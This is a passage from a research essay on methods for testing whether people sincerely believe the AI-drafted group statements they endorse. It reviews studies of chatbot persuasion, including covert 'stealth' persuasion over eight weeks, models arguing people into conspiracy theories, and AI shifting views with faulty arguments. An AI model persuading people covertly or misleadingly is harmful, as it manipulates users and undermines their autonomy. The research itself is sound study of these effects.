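These studies make it less likely that authorship has a large effect on endorsement. But they used texts that argued for one side, and did not present them as the view of the reader's own group. Few people had strong opinions about the policies, either.

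Labels can matter much more when they name an opponent. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked people in the San Francisco area about a plan for nuclear disarmament. When the researchers attributed the plan to Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 44% when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev. A study of group statements could similarly tell people that a member on the other side of the question had drafted the text.

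A label on a group statement could also tell members how the system works, for example that it chose this draft because a model predicted they would rank it highly. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced persuasion. If endorsement fell after such a label was added, some of it had depended on members not knowing how the draft was chosen.

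An average effect can be near zero because opposite reactions cancel out, for example if enthusiasts for AI rate a text higher when it is labelled as AI-written and sceptics rate it lower. Gallegos and colleagues found that older people were about three points less persuaded when the text was labelled as coming from AI rather than from a human. An effect also doesn't prove that people don't believe what they endorse, since someone may sincerely believe a claim because she trusts whoever made it.

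### Paraphrases and opposites

People who believe a statement should also endorse a paraphrase of it. Researchers can test this by showing people the group's statement, giving them another task, and then showing them a paraphrase. Helen and Omar should endorse both, and so should Ruth if the paraphrase serves her purpose equally well. Daniel might not, since the group's procedure did not produce the new wording. Tom and Grace might both endorse a statement about "a dying person" but disagree about a paraphrase that says "a person in the last months of life".

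Ratings also vary when the wording stays the same. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues discarded the ratings of about three in ten participants, who were too inconsistent when they rated the same text twice. A study of paraphrases therefore needs some participants to rate the original wording twice, to measure this variation.

Asking some participants about a claim and others about its opposite is a better way to detect acquiescence. Suppose participants are randomly split in half, and 80% of one half agree with the claim while 35% of the other half agree with its opposite. Because the two halves are alike and the shares add up to 115%, at least 15% of people would have agreed with whichever version they saw.

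However, a whole group statement is hard to negate. The one on compulsory voting made three separate points, so its strict negation is that at least one of them is mistaken. Someone could accept that while liking the other two. Negating one clause at a time would be better, as in "the government should not spend money on raising turnout".

Survey research shows that either version of the test can easily mislead. In an American survey that Donald Rugg described in 1941, 46% of people said that the country should forbid speeches against democracy. When asked whether it should allow such speeches, 62% of another group said no. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, but "forbid" sounds harsher. In the mid-1980s, more than 60% of Americans said that the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", while only about a quarter said so about "welfare". Some respondents may have had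 no stable view, but others may have taken "welfare" to mean a particular programme that they disliked, in which case their beliefs about the two things were consistent.

A paraphrase can also be less clear than the original. Omar preferred the group's text because it was clear, so he may rate a clumsy version lower even though his belief is the same. Asking people to rate quality and agreement separately, as the DeepMind studies did, would help identify such cases.

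### Naming who pays

Readers can endorse a general sentence without considering what a policy would cost or whom it would exclude. Researchers can test how much endorsement depends on this by replacing one sentence with a more precise version and recording who withdraws their support. "The government should invest in raising turnout" might become "the government should spend more on raising turnout and add £5 a year to every household's council tax". For assisted dying, the precise version might limit eligibility to patients with less than six months to live, which would exclude the woman with motor neurone disease.

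Tom would keep his endorsement of that version and Grace would withdraw hers, which would show that they had understood the original differently. Ruth might prefer the precise text because it contains an actual safeguard. Priya would still endorse the statement, but Helen and Omar would do so only if six months was the sort of limit they had in mind.

Mentioning a cost or a benefit can have a large effect on support for a proposal. In January 2019, the health research organisation KFF found that 56% of Americans favoured a national "Medicare for All" plan. Support fell from 56% to 37% when people heard that most Americans would pay more in taxes, but rose from 56% to 71% when they heard that the plan would guarantee health insurance as a right. Each addition made the proposal more exact but also gave people a new consideration, so the lower figure isn't obviously a truer measure of support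 than the higher one.

A precise statement says more than a general one, so readers have more to reject. Someone can firmly believe that the government should raise turnout and still object to paying for it through council tax. The main danger is therefore concluding that everyone who withdraws their endorsement never believed the general claim.

Offering several precise versions of a statement reduces the risk of mistaking vagueness for agreement. Suppose Amir, Beth, Carl, Dora and Elin all endorse the general sentence about turnout and then see three versions, each with a different way of paying for it. If each person supports at least one version but no version has more than three supporters, they may well agree that the government should spend something, but they don't agree on a policy. If all five endorse the same version, it is much harder to attribute their agreement to vagueness.

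Researchers also have to check that the version meant to be more precise actually is. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 texts modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Simulated readers largely agreed on how to apply the ten that sounded vague, but disagreed on how to apply the ten that sounded concrete. When language models rated each text's ambiguity directly, their ranking was nearly the reverse of the one based on the readers' disagreement. The researchers designed the texts to expose this weakness, so it may be less severe with ordinary texts, but a model's rating is not enough to establish that a text is precise.

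No study of AI-drafted group statements described here has recorded who withdraws their endorsement when the text states a downside. The closest result comes from a small study of *Agora*, in which a comparison group revised its statements until they were predicted to get as much support as those written with the full system. The comparison group's statements were still of lower quality. This suggests that a text can reach a given level of support without being especially good, although the support was predicted, not measured from real endorsements.

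### Judging cases

If people share a moral belief, they should usually judge new cases similarly. In 1960, James Prothro and Charles Grigg reported that at least 94% of the voters they surveyed in two American cities endorsed general principles of democracy, such as the freedom of minorities to seek majority support. But when asked about specific cases, only 63% would have allowed a speech in their city against churches and religion, and 44% would have allowed a Communist to speak in favour of Communism.

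For each case, researchers should ask participants what the group statement implies and what they themselves think should happen. Ruth would say that the assisted dying statement allows a doctor to help a man with three months to live, but that no doctor should. Tom and Grace would disagree about what the statement implies for the woman with motor neurone disease. Daniel can say what the statement implies but has no settled view of his own. Helen's two answers should match, and so should Omar's, though Omar would have given the same answers about what should happen before he read the statement.

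Dong and colleagues have developed a good way to ask the first question. In their study of university speech policies, they told people to apply each policy as written, "like a referee applying the rules of a game", whatever they thought of it. People said whether the policy permitted each case and, separately, whether it prohibited it. Answering no to both means that the policy doesn't settle the matter. The researchers turn the two answers into a score $x_k$ for each person, which is 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited and 0.5 when the two answers are the same. For $\ell$ people, the ambiguity score for one case then splits into two parts:

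$$4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} x_k(1-x_k) \;+\; 4s^2$$

The first part measures how undecided individual readers are. The second measures how far they differ from one another, with $s^2$ as the variance of their scores. Suppose three of five endorsers say the statement permits helping the woman with motor neurone disease and two say it prohibits this. The score is 0.96, and all of it comes from differences between readers, which reveals a hidden disagreement. Now suppose a nurse wants to help a patient to die. The statement has a gap here because it mentions only doctors, so all five answer no to both questions. The score is 1, and none of it comes from differences between readers.

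Someone who answers yes to both questions also gets 0.5, although the two answers contradict each other. Priya might well answer this way. Anyone using the method to study endorsement should therefore count people who answer yes to both separately from people who answer no to both.

The exercise can be short. In the study of speech policies, people took a median of 18 minutes to judge 20 cases under each of two policies, or about four and a half minutes for ten cases under one policy. The ranking of policies by ambiguity from ten cases and ten simulated readers correlated at 0.87 with the ranking from all 20 cases and 30 readers.

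Good cases have to be realistic and close to the boundary. Dong and colleagues wrote them by giving a language model two group statements on the same question and prompting it for scenarios that would comply with one and violate the other. For the question of whether to reduce the number of people in prison, the model produced a legal presumption against sentences of under 12 months for minor non-violent offences, which judges could depart from only by giving written reasons. Two people who agree that prison should be "a last resort" could easily disagree about this rule.

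People who share moral beliefs can still reach different verdicts. One person might oppose the sentencing rule because she expects it to increase burglary, and another might support it because he doesn't. Researchers could state the likely effects in the case or ask people what effects they expect. Agreement can mislead too, because people with very different principles give the same verdict on easy cases. It would be useful to check whether people who endorsed the statement agree with one another about cases more than they agree with people who rejected it.

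People may also read a text as saying what they want it to say. In a 2010 study, Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani asked nearly 1,000 law students about ambiguous statutes. When students judged whether a statute was ambiguous to them, their policy preferences strongly affected their answers. The bias disappeared when they judged whether ordinary readers would agree on its meaning. Asking participants how other people in their group would apply the statement might avoid this bias too.

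### Three separate answers

The most direct approach is to use separate questions instead of one that measures several things at once. After reading the statement, each participant could answer yes, no or "no view" to "I believe this", "I can live with this" and "this fairly reports our discussion".

| Participant | "I believe this" | "I can live with this" | "This fairly reports our discussion" |
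|---|---|---|---|
| Helen, newly persuaded | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Omar, who already agreed | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Ruth, who accepts it for a purpose | No | Yes | Yes or no |
| Daniel, who trusts the process | No view | Yes | Yes |
| Priya, who wants to finish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom and Grace, who read it differently | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |

The questions identify Ruth and Daniel, whom a single rating would count as agreeing. They don't distinguish Helen from Omar, and they can't show what Tom and Grace mean by "dying". Priya would answer yes to everything, so researchers could add a plainly false claim about the discussion and see whether she agrees with that too.

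People should answer all three questions instead of choosing one, since somebody may believe a statement and also think it reports the discussion fairly. The "no view" option is important for participants like Daniel. In a survey published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act". About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when the question first invited them to say they had none.

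Negotiators have long used similar distinctions. During the Northern Ireland peace process, Colin Irwin worked with the political parties on a series of opinion polls in which people could rate a proposal as essential, desirable, acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. "Acceptable" meant that they would not have chosen it but could live with it, and "tolerable" meant that they did not want it but would put up with it as part of a lasting settlement. Negotiators could see from the answers which concessions each community could bear, which they could not have learned by asking only whether people agreed.

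The main weakness is that the answers are still self-reports. Ruth might tick "I believe this" while absorbed in the work on safeguards. Some people may choose "I can live with this", which sounds generous, to avoid admitting that they object. Comparing the answers with people's judgements of cases would expose some of these errors.

### What the published data already allow

The page *Habermas Machine Dataset* lists four tables in the data that Tessler and colleagues released. The tables contain participants' comparisons of candidate statements, final preferences, position ratings and answers to the survey after each round. Researchers can use them for parts of some tests, but most tests need new participants.

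| Test | What the public data allow | What needs new participants |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched statements | Choosing texts, since all the groups in the citizens' assembly discussed the same nine questions | Ratings of texts written for other groups |
| Authorship labels | Choosing texts | The whole comparison, since everyone knew that an algorithm had written the statements |
| Paraphrases and opposites | Choosing texts | Ratings of the new wordings |
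| Greater precision | Comparing how the same person rated vaguer and more specific drafts | Texts that name a cost, and a record of who withdraws |
| Judging cases | Measuring how other readers apply the statements | Judgements from the people who endorsed them |
| Separate answers | Comparing ratings with answers to the survey after each round | The three questions themselves |

The survey data could be the quickest to use. The published totals give only a wide range for how often people preferred the group's text to their own while reporting no change of view. Matching each person's two answers should replace that range with a single figure. Researchers could then check how strongly those people endorsed the text and whether their position ratings also stayed the same. Linking the tables takes some care because the position ratings aren't labelled by round. Dong and colleagues matched them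 by participant and question.

The comparison of drafts would also improve on existing work, because Dong and colleagues measured the ambiguity of only the 612 winning statements, which were written for different groups. The public table also has ratings of the losing drafts that participants saw. If participants consistently rated vaguer drafts higher than the others they saw in the same round, that would be better evidence that vagueness increases support, although the drafts would differ in other ways too.

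Researchers can take mismatched statements from the assembly, which has between 72 and 82 winning texts on each of the eight policy questions that Dong and colleagues analysed. Researchers should read the texts before showing them to anyone, because Dong's team had to cut stray material from 29 of them. One statement on prisons, for example, also contained praise for "this tool" for helping participants overcome their fear of working in groups.

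## What can be learned by following the person afterwards?

Beliefs carry over from one setting to another, but a single online session is only one setting. Researchers who contact participants again can check whether a new view has lasted, survives an objection, and has spread to related questions, and whether people will give anything up for it. None of the studies of AI-drafted group statements described so far did this. The nearest evidence comes from people who talked to a chatbot about politics, usually one that argued for a particular side. A group statement is meant to express common ground, so any change of view it produces may fade faster or more slowly than in the chatbot studies.

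### Weeks and months later

Most of the opinion change that a persuasive chatbot produces is gone within months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated a political statement before and after talking to a language model that was trying to change their minds. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 2,782 people rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months after a conversation. In two of the experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

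Warmer feelings may fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. Those who discussed Republicans felt warmer towards them straight afterwards, but a week later the two groups no longer differed reliably.

A chatbot that asks questions might have a more lasting effect than one that argues, because people have to supply the reasons themselves. The Stanford working paper *Beyond argumentation* tested this "Socratic" dialogue in two experiments with 5,000 participants. The first covered mental illness and gun regulation, and the second covered abortion, handguns and voter ID. People with extreme positions became more moderate than those in a comparison group whose chatbot only corrected their grammar. After a month,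 only some of the effects remained.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known case of a lasting change. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that answered with evidence tailored to each person. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later.

In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers released corrected data that September, in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, and the main findings stand. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk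 conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

Conspiracy theories are factual claims, and someone who has learned of good evidence against one still has that evidence two months later. What people learn about the factual side of a moral question might last in the same way. If Carl learns from a group statement that fines raise turnout, he may remember this long after he has forgotten the statement's trade-off between fairness and freedom.

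Agreement that fades after the session may still have been sincere. Helen could leave convinced that the law can protect elderly people from their families, then forget the details and hear a friend's story about an aunt whose children pressed her to die. If she opposes assisted dying again a month later, she has changed her mind twice, and both changes may have been sincere.

A lasting change doesn't prove that the arguments persuaded anyone either, as the research on choice blindness showed. People may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it to be consistent. A follow-up is more convincing if a different organisation runs it, words the question differently and doesn't mention the earlier session.

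A follow-up also needs a comparison group, because opinions drift for other reasons. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) tested whether people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot still differed from a neutral group after two weeks, and how much that difference had changed since the conversation. An effect can lose most of its size and still pass the first test.

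Measuring opinions several times in one session cannot replace a later follow-up. In the experiment by Li and colleagues on reflecting before a group discussion, all three measurements fell within about half an hour. Even in that time, the chatbot's apparent effect depended on when opinions were measured. By the second measurement, 30.1% of those who had reflected with a chatbot had changed their rating, compared with 17.4% of those who had watched a video. By the third, after the group discussion, average movement was almost the same in both conditions (0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale).

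The setting matters too. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that one openly persuasive conversation in a survey experiment moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points, while a chatbot that argued covertly during eight weeks of ordinary use moved them by about one point. This may be partly because the topic rarely came up in ordinary use, but people paid to concentrate on one issue may also be unusually easy to persuade.

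### Objections and related questions

A view that someone gives up at the first objection may seem too weak to count as a belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model argued for the theory with some people and against it with others, and could move beliefs in either direction. The researchers later reversed the increase in belief by correcting what the model had said in the theory's favour.

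But those people may well have believed the theory until they learned that the case for it was bad, and then given it up, as a reasonable believer should. Even long-held beliefs can give way easily. In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis had students read attacks on health advice that almost everybody accepted, such as brushing one's teeth after every meal. The students had probably believed the advice since childhood but had never had to defend it. Their agreement fell from about 13 to about 7 on a 15-point scale.

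Researchers could learn more by presenting each person with two objections and checking which one affects their view. Helen changed her mind about assisted dying because she came to think safeguards work, so evidence that doctors often ignore those safeguards should trouble her more than an argument that the drugs are expensive. If Omar's support rests on personal choice, neither objection should trouble him much. Priya might agree with both objections, just as she agreed with the statement.

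Researchers can also test for a change of belief by asking about related issues. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that people who had discussed one conspiracy theory with a chatbot also believed less in others it had not mentioned, which makes sense if the theories all draw on the same distrust of official accounts. *Beyond argumentation* found very little spread to issues that participants had not discussed. That is weak evidence against a change of belief, because somebody who becomes more moderate about abortion has no particular reason to think differently about voter ID.

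For a group statement on assisted dying, researchers should ask some questions that a new belief ought to affect, such as whether hospices may offer assisted dying, and some that it ought not to affect, such as what the speed limit should be. If only the answers to the related questions change, a new belief is a good explanation. If both sets of answers change, participants may simply have become more agreeable. If the related answers don't change, the result is harder to interpret, since people often fail to notice what their beliefs imply.

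### Actions that cost something

People give up nothing by clicking "agree", so giving up money or time should be better evidence of belief. In the second Stanford experiment, people with extreme positions gave more across party lines after the Socratic dialogue, which party loyalty can't easily explain. But people may donate out of goodwill towards their opponents, or to seem fair-minded, without having changed their view of abortion.

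It also matters whether people actually donate. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025) is a registered plan for experiments with the same platform, topic and comparison conditions as the Stanford paper. It lists willingness to donate as a yes-or-no outcome, which does not measure how much a person would give up.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Most donors probably already believed that helping children is good, and the conversation may have only made the cause more vivid or made refusing awkward. A person's actions can therefore change without a change in the moral belief behind them.

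Ratings can also change more than behaviour does. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, the model raised and lowered belief substantially. But when participants then wrote posts for a mock social media site, arguments for a theory had little effect on what they wrote, while arguments against it had a large effect. People may hesitate to publicly support a theory they only half believe.

Voting is an action outside the study. Fishkin, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, followed up a large experiment in human deliberation after a year and asked whether people's considered judgements had influenced their votes in the US midterm elections. But votes are hard to trace to one belief because a candidate stands for many policies.

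Failing to act proves even less. Helen may sincerely support assisted dying and still prefer to spend £5 on lunch.

### Asking for reasons

Researchers can also ask each person a month later why they hold their view, and compare the answer with their original paragraph and the group statement. Helen's reason should appear in the statement but not in her paragraph, while Omar's should appear in both. Daniel might talk only about the process.

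In the Stanford study, people who became more moderate had considered other perspectives more, but their arguments had not improved. Researchers who scored only the quality of the arguments would have missed the change. Researchers can also see a change that did not happen, because people can repeat a phrase from the statement without understanding it or invent a reason when asked for one.

Researchers can also compare a change of view with the changes that careful discussion produces. In a Deliberative Poll, a representative sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts, and then answer the survey again. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, took 65 proposals from four American polls and had 4,088 people talk with one of six language models, either about the proposals or about travel.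 On average, views on the proposals moved in similar directions after the conversations about them and after the polls. The conversations about travel produced no such pattern.

The resemblance was partial. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the polls, but did not narrow after the AI conversations. The spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, though the rise did not differ reliably from the one in the travel group.

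The comparison also assumes that the polls change minds mainly through information, reflection and discussion. Even if they do, an AI could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments, as Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* The researchers measured views straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted.

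### Do people who share considerations also share preferences?

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) describes the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures reasons across a whole group. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue, called considerations, and rank a handful of policy options. For example, a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia considered whether erosion was damaging the coral reefs, and ranked options from surfacing the road to closing it.

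For each pair of people, the researchers calculate how closely their considerations match ($c$) and how closely their preferences match ($p$). Both figures are rank correlations, so −1 means opposite orders. The index depends on the gap between the two. In the notation of Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, slightly simplified, it is:

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } |c - p| \text{ over all pairs}$$

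A score of 1 means that any two people agree about the options exactly as much as they agree about the considerations. They might agree about both or disagree about both.

A made-up example shows why this differs from measuring agreement. Amir, Elin and Carl rank four considerations about compulsory voting, giving 1 to the one they agree with most.

| Consideration | Amir | Elin | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
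| Everyone has a duty to vote | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Parties ignore people who don't vote | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fines hit the poor hardest | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody should have to take part in politics | 4 | 4 | 3 |

They also rank three options: fines, spending on turnout, and no change. Amir ranks them in that order. Elin puts spending first, then fines, then no change. Carl puts spending first, then no change, then fines. After reading a group statement, Amir and Carl both adopt Elin's order, but nobody's considerations change.

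| Pair | Match on considerations | Match on options before | Gap before | Match on options after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Elin | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Amir and Carl | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Elin and Carl | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |

The average gap rises from 0.3 to about 0.87, so the index falls from 0.40 to −0.73, even though the group now agrees completely about what to do. If all three had also come to rank the considerations the same way, the index would have risen to 1.

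In the rainforest jury, the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. It rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied. In a Swedish study, it improved in two groups that deliberated but not in one that only answered the survey twice.

The index helps detect people who go along with a conclusion when their reasons support a different one. But it would also rise if people conformed on both considerations and preferences. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that people answered in private, and that pairs who still disagreed also became more consistent. The second point is stronger, because people can defer to a group even when they answer in private.

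People who genuinely agree on a moral claim can still score low on the index if they believe it for different reasons, as in Rawls's overlapping consensus. A high score also doesn't guarantee that people mean the same thing by the claim. Tom and Grace might give identical answers to every item and still disagree about who counts as dying, unless one of the options defined the term.

This kind of measurement is needed even when a discussion is courteous. Flechtner reviewed 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents. They scored about as well as human discussions for respect and justification, but the index rose only slightly, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. This is another reason for caution when AI agents endorse statements for their users.

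### One experiment that combines the tests

A single experiment could use several of these measures. Suppose groups of five consider whether doctors should be allowed to help dying patients end their lives. Everyone first rates the position and writes a paragraph. The researchers then randomly assign each group to one of three conditions:

- **Own-group text:** members read and criticise a statement that the machine wrote for their group, then rate a revised version.
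- **Mismatched text:** members do the same with a statement written for another group, after a general warning that some texts come from elsewhere.
- **Discussion without a text:** members spend the same time replying to one another's paragraphs.

The third condition improves on the 2024 control group, whose members read one another's opinions but could not reply to them. Everyone rates the position again at the end, and once more a month later in a survey under another name. In that survey, each person also receives £5 to keep or to donate to a campaign for or against changing the law. The delay makes people less likely to donate out of loyalty to their group.

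| State | Endorsement of the text | Position at the end | Position after a month | The £5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shared belief (Helen) | Higher for own-group text | Moves towards the text | Much of the change remains | More likely to support the new position |
| Better articulation (Omar) | Higher for own-group text | No change | No change | Same as without a text |
| Acceptance (Ruth) | Depends on which text serves the purpose | May move during the session | Back to the first rating | Same as without a text |
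| Ratification (Daniel) | Higher for own-group text | Little change | No change | Same as without a text |
| Acquiescence (Priya) | Equally high for both | No consistent change | No consistent change | Same as without a text |
| Same words understood differently (Tom and Grace) | Higher for own-group text | May move towards the text | The change may remain | May support the same campaign |

Some of these rows are hard to tell apart. Omar and Daniel differ mainly in their first position rating, which already fits the text for Omar and is neutral for Daniel. Tom and Grace could have exactly the same ratings as Helen, so the later survey should include a case such as the woman with motor neurone disease. If Helen's sincere belief fades within the month, her ratings will look like Ruth's.

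The sample has to be large because the effect after a month will probably be small. Let $d$ be the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, and $r$ the correlation between a person's first and later ratings. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each condition needs about this many people:

$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2} \times (1 - r^2) \times \big(1 + (m - 1)\rho\big)$$

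The last factor is the design effect. People who have been in the same group tend to give similar answers, so five of them provide less information than five strangers. Here $m$ is the group size and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. With $m = 5$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4.

Li and colleagues planned their experiment to detect a difference of about 0.30. If 40% of an effect that size remained after a month, the difference would be 0.12. The table assumes that $r$ is 0.7 and that one person in five doesn't answer the later survey.

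| Step | At the end of the session ($d = 0.30$) | After a month ($d = 0.12$) |
|---|---|---|
| People per condition, if all were independent | 175 | 1,091 |
| After using the first rating to reduce noise | 90 | 557 |
| After applying the design effect | 126 | 780 |
| After allowing for people who drop out | 126 | 975 |
| Groups of five per condition | 26 | 195 |
| Participants in all three conditions | 390 | 2,925 |

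The full experiment would therefore need about half as many people as Tessler and colleagues recruited in 2024. It could also detect a rise of about seven percentage points, from 20% to 27%, in the share who donate to one of the campaigns.

An immediate effect of 0.30 may be optimistic, since a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot produced 0.36 and a group statement isn't written to persuade. The mismatched text may also change some minds, which would further reduce the difference between the two text conditions. If that difference were only 0.06 after a month, detecting it would take four times as many people, or 11,700.
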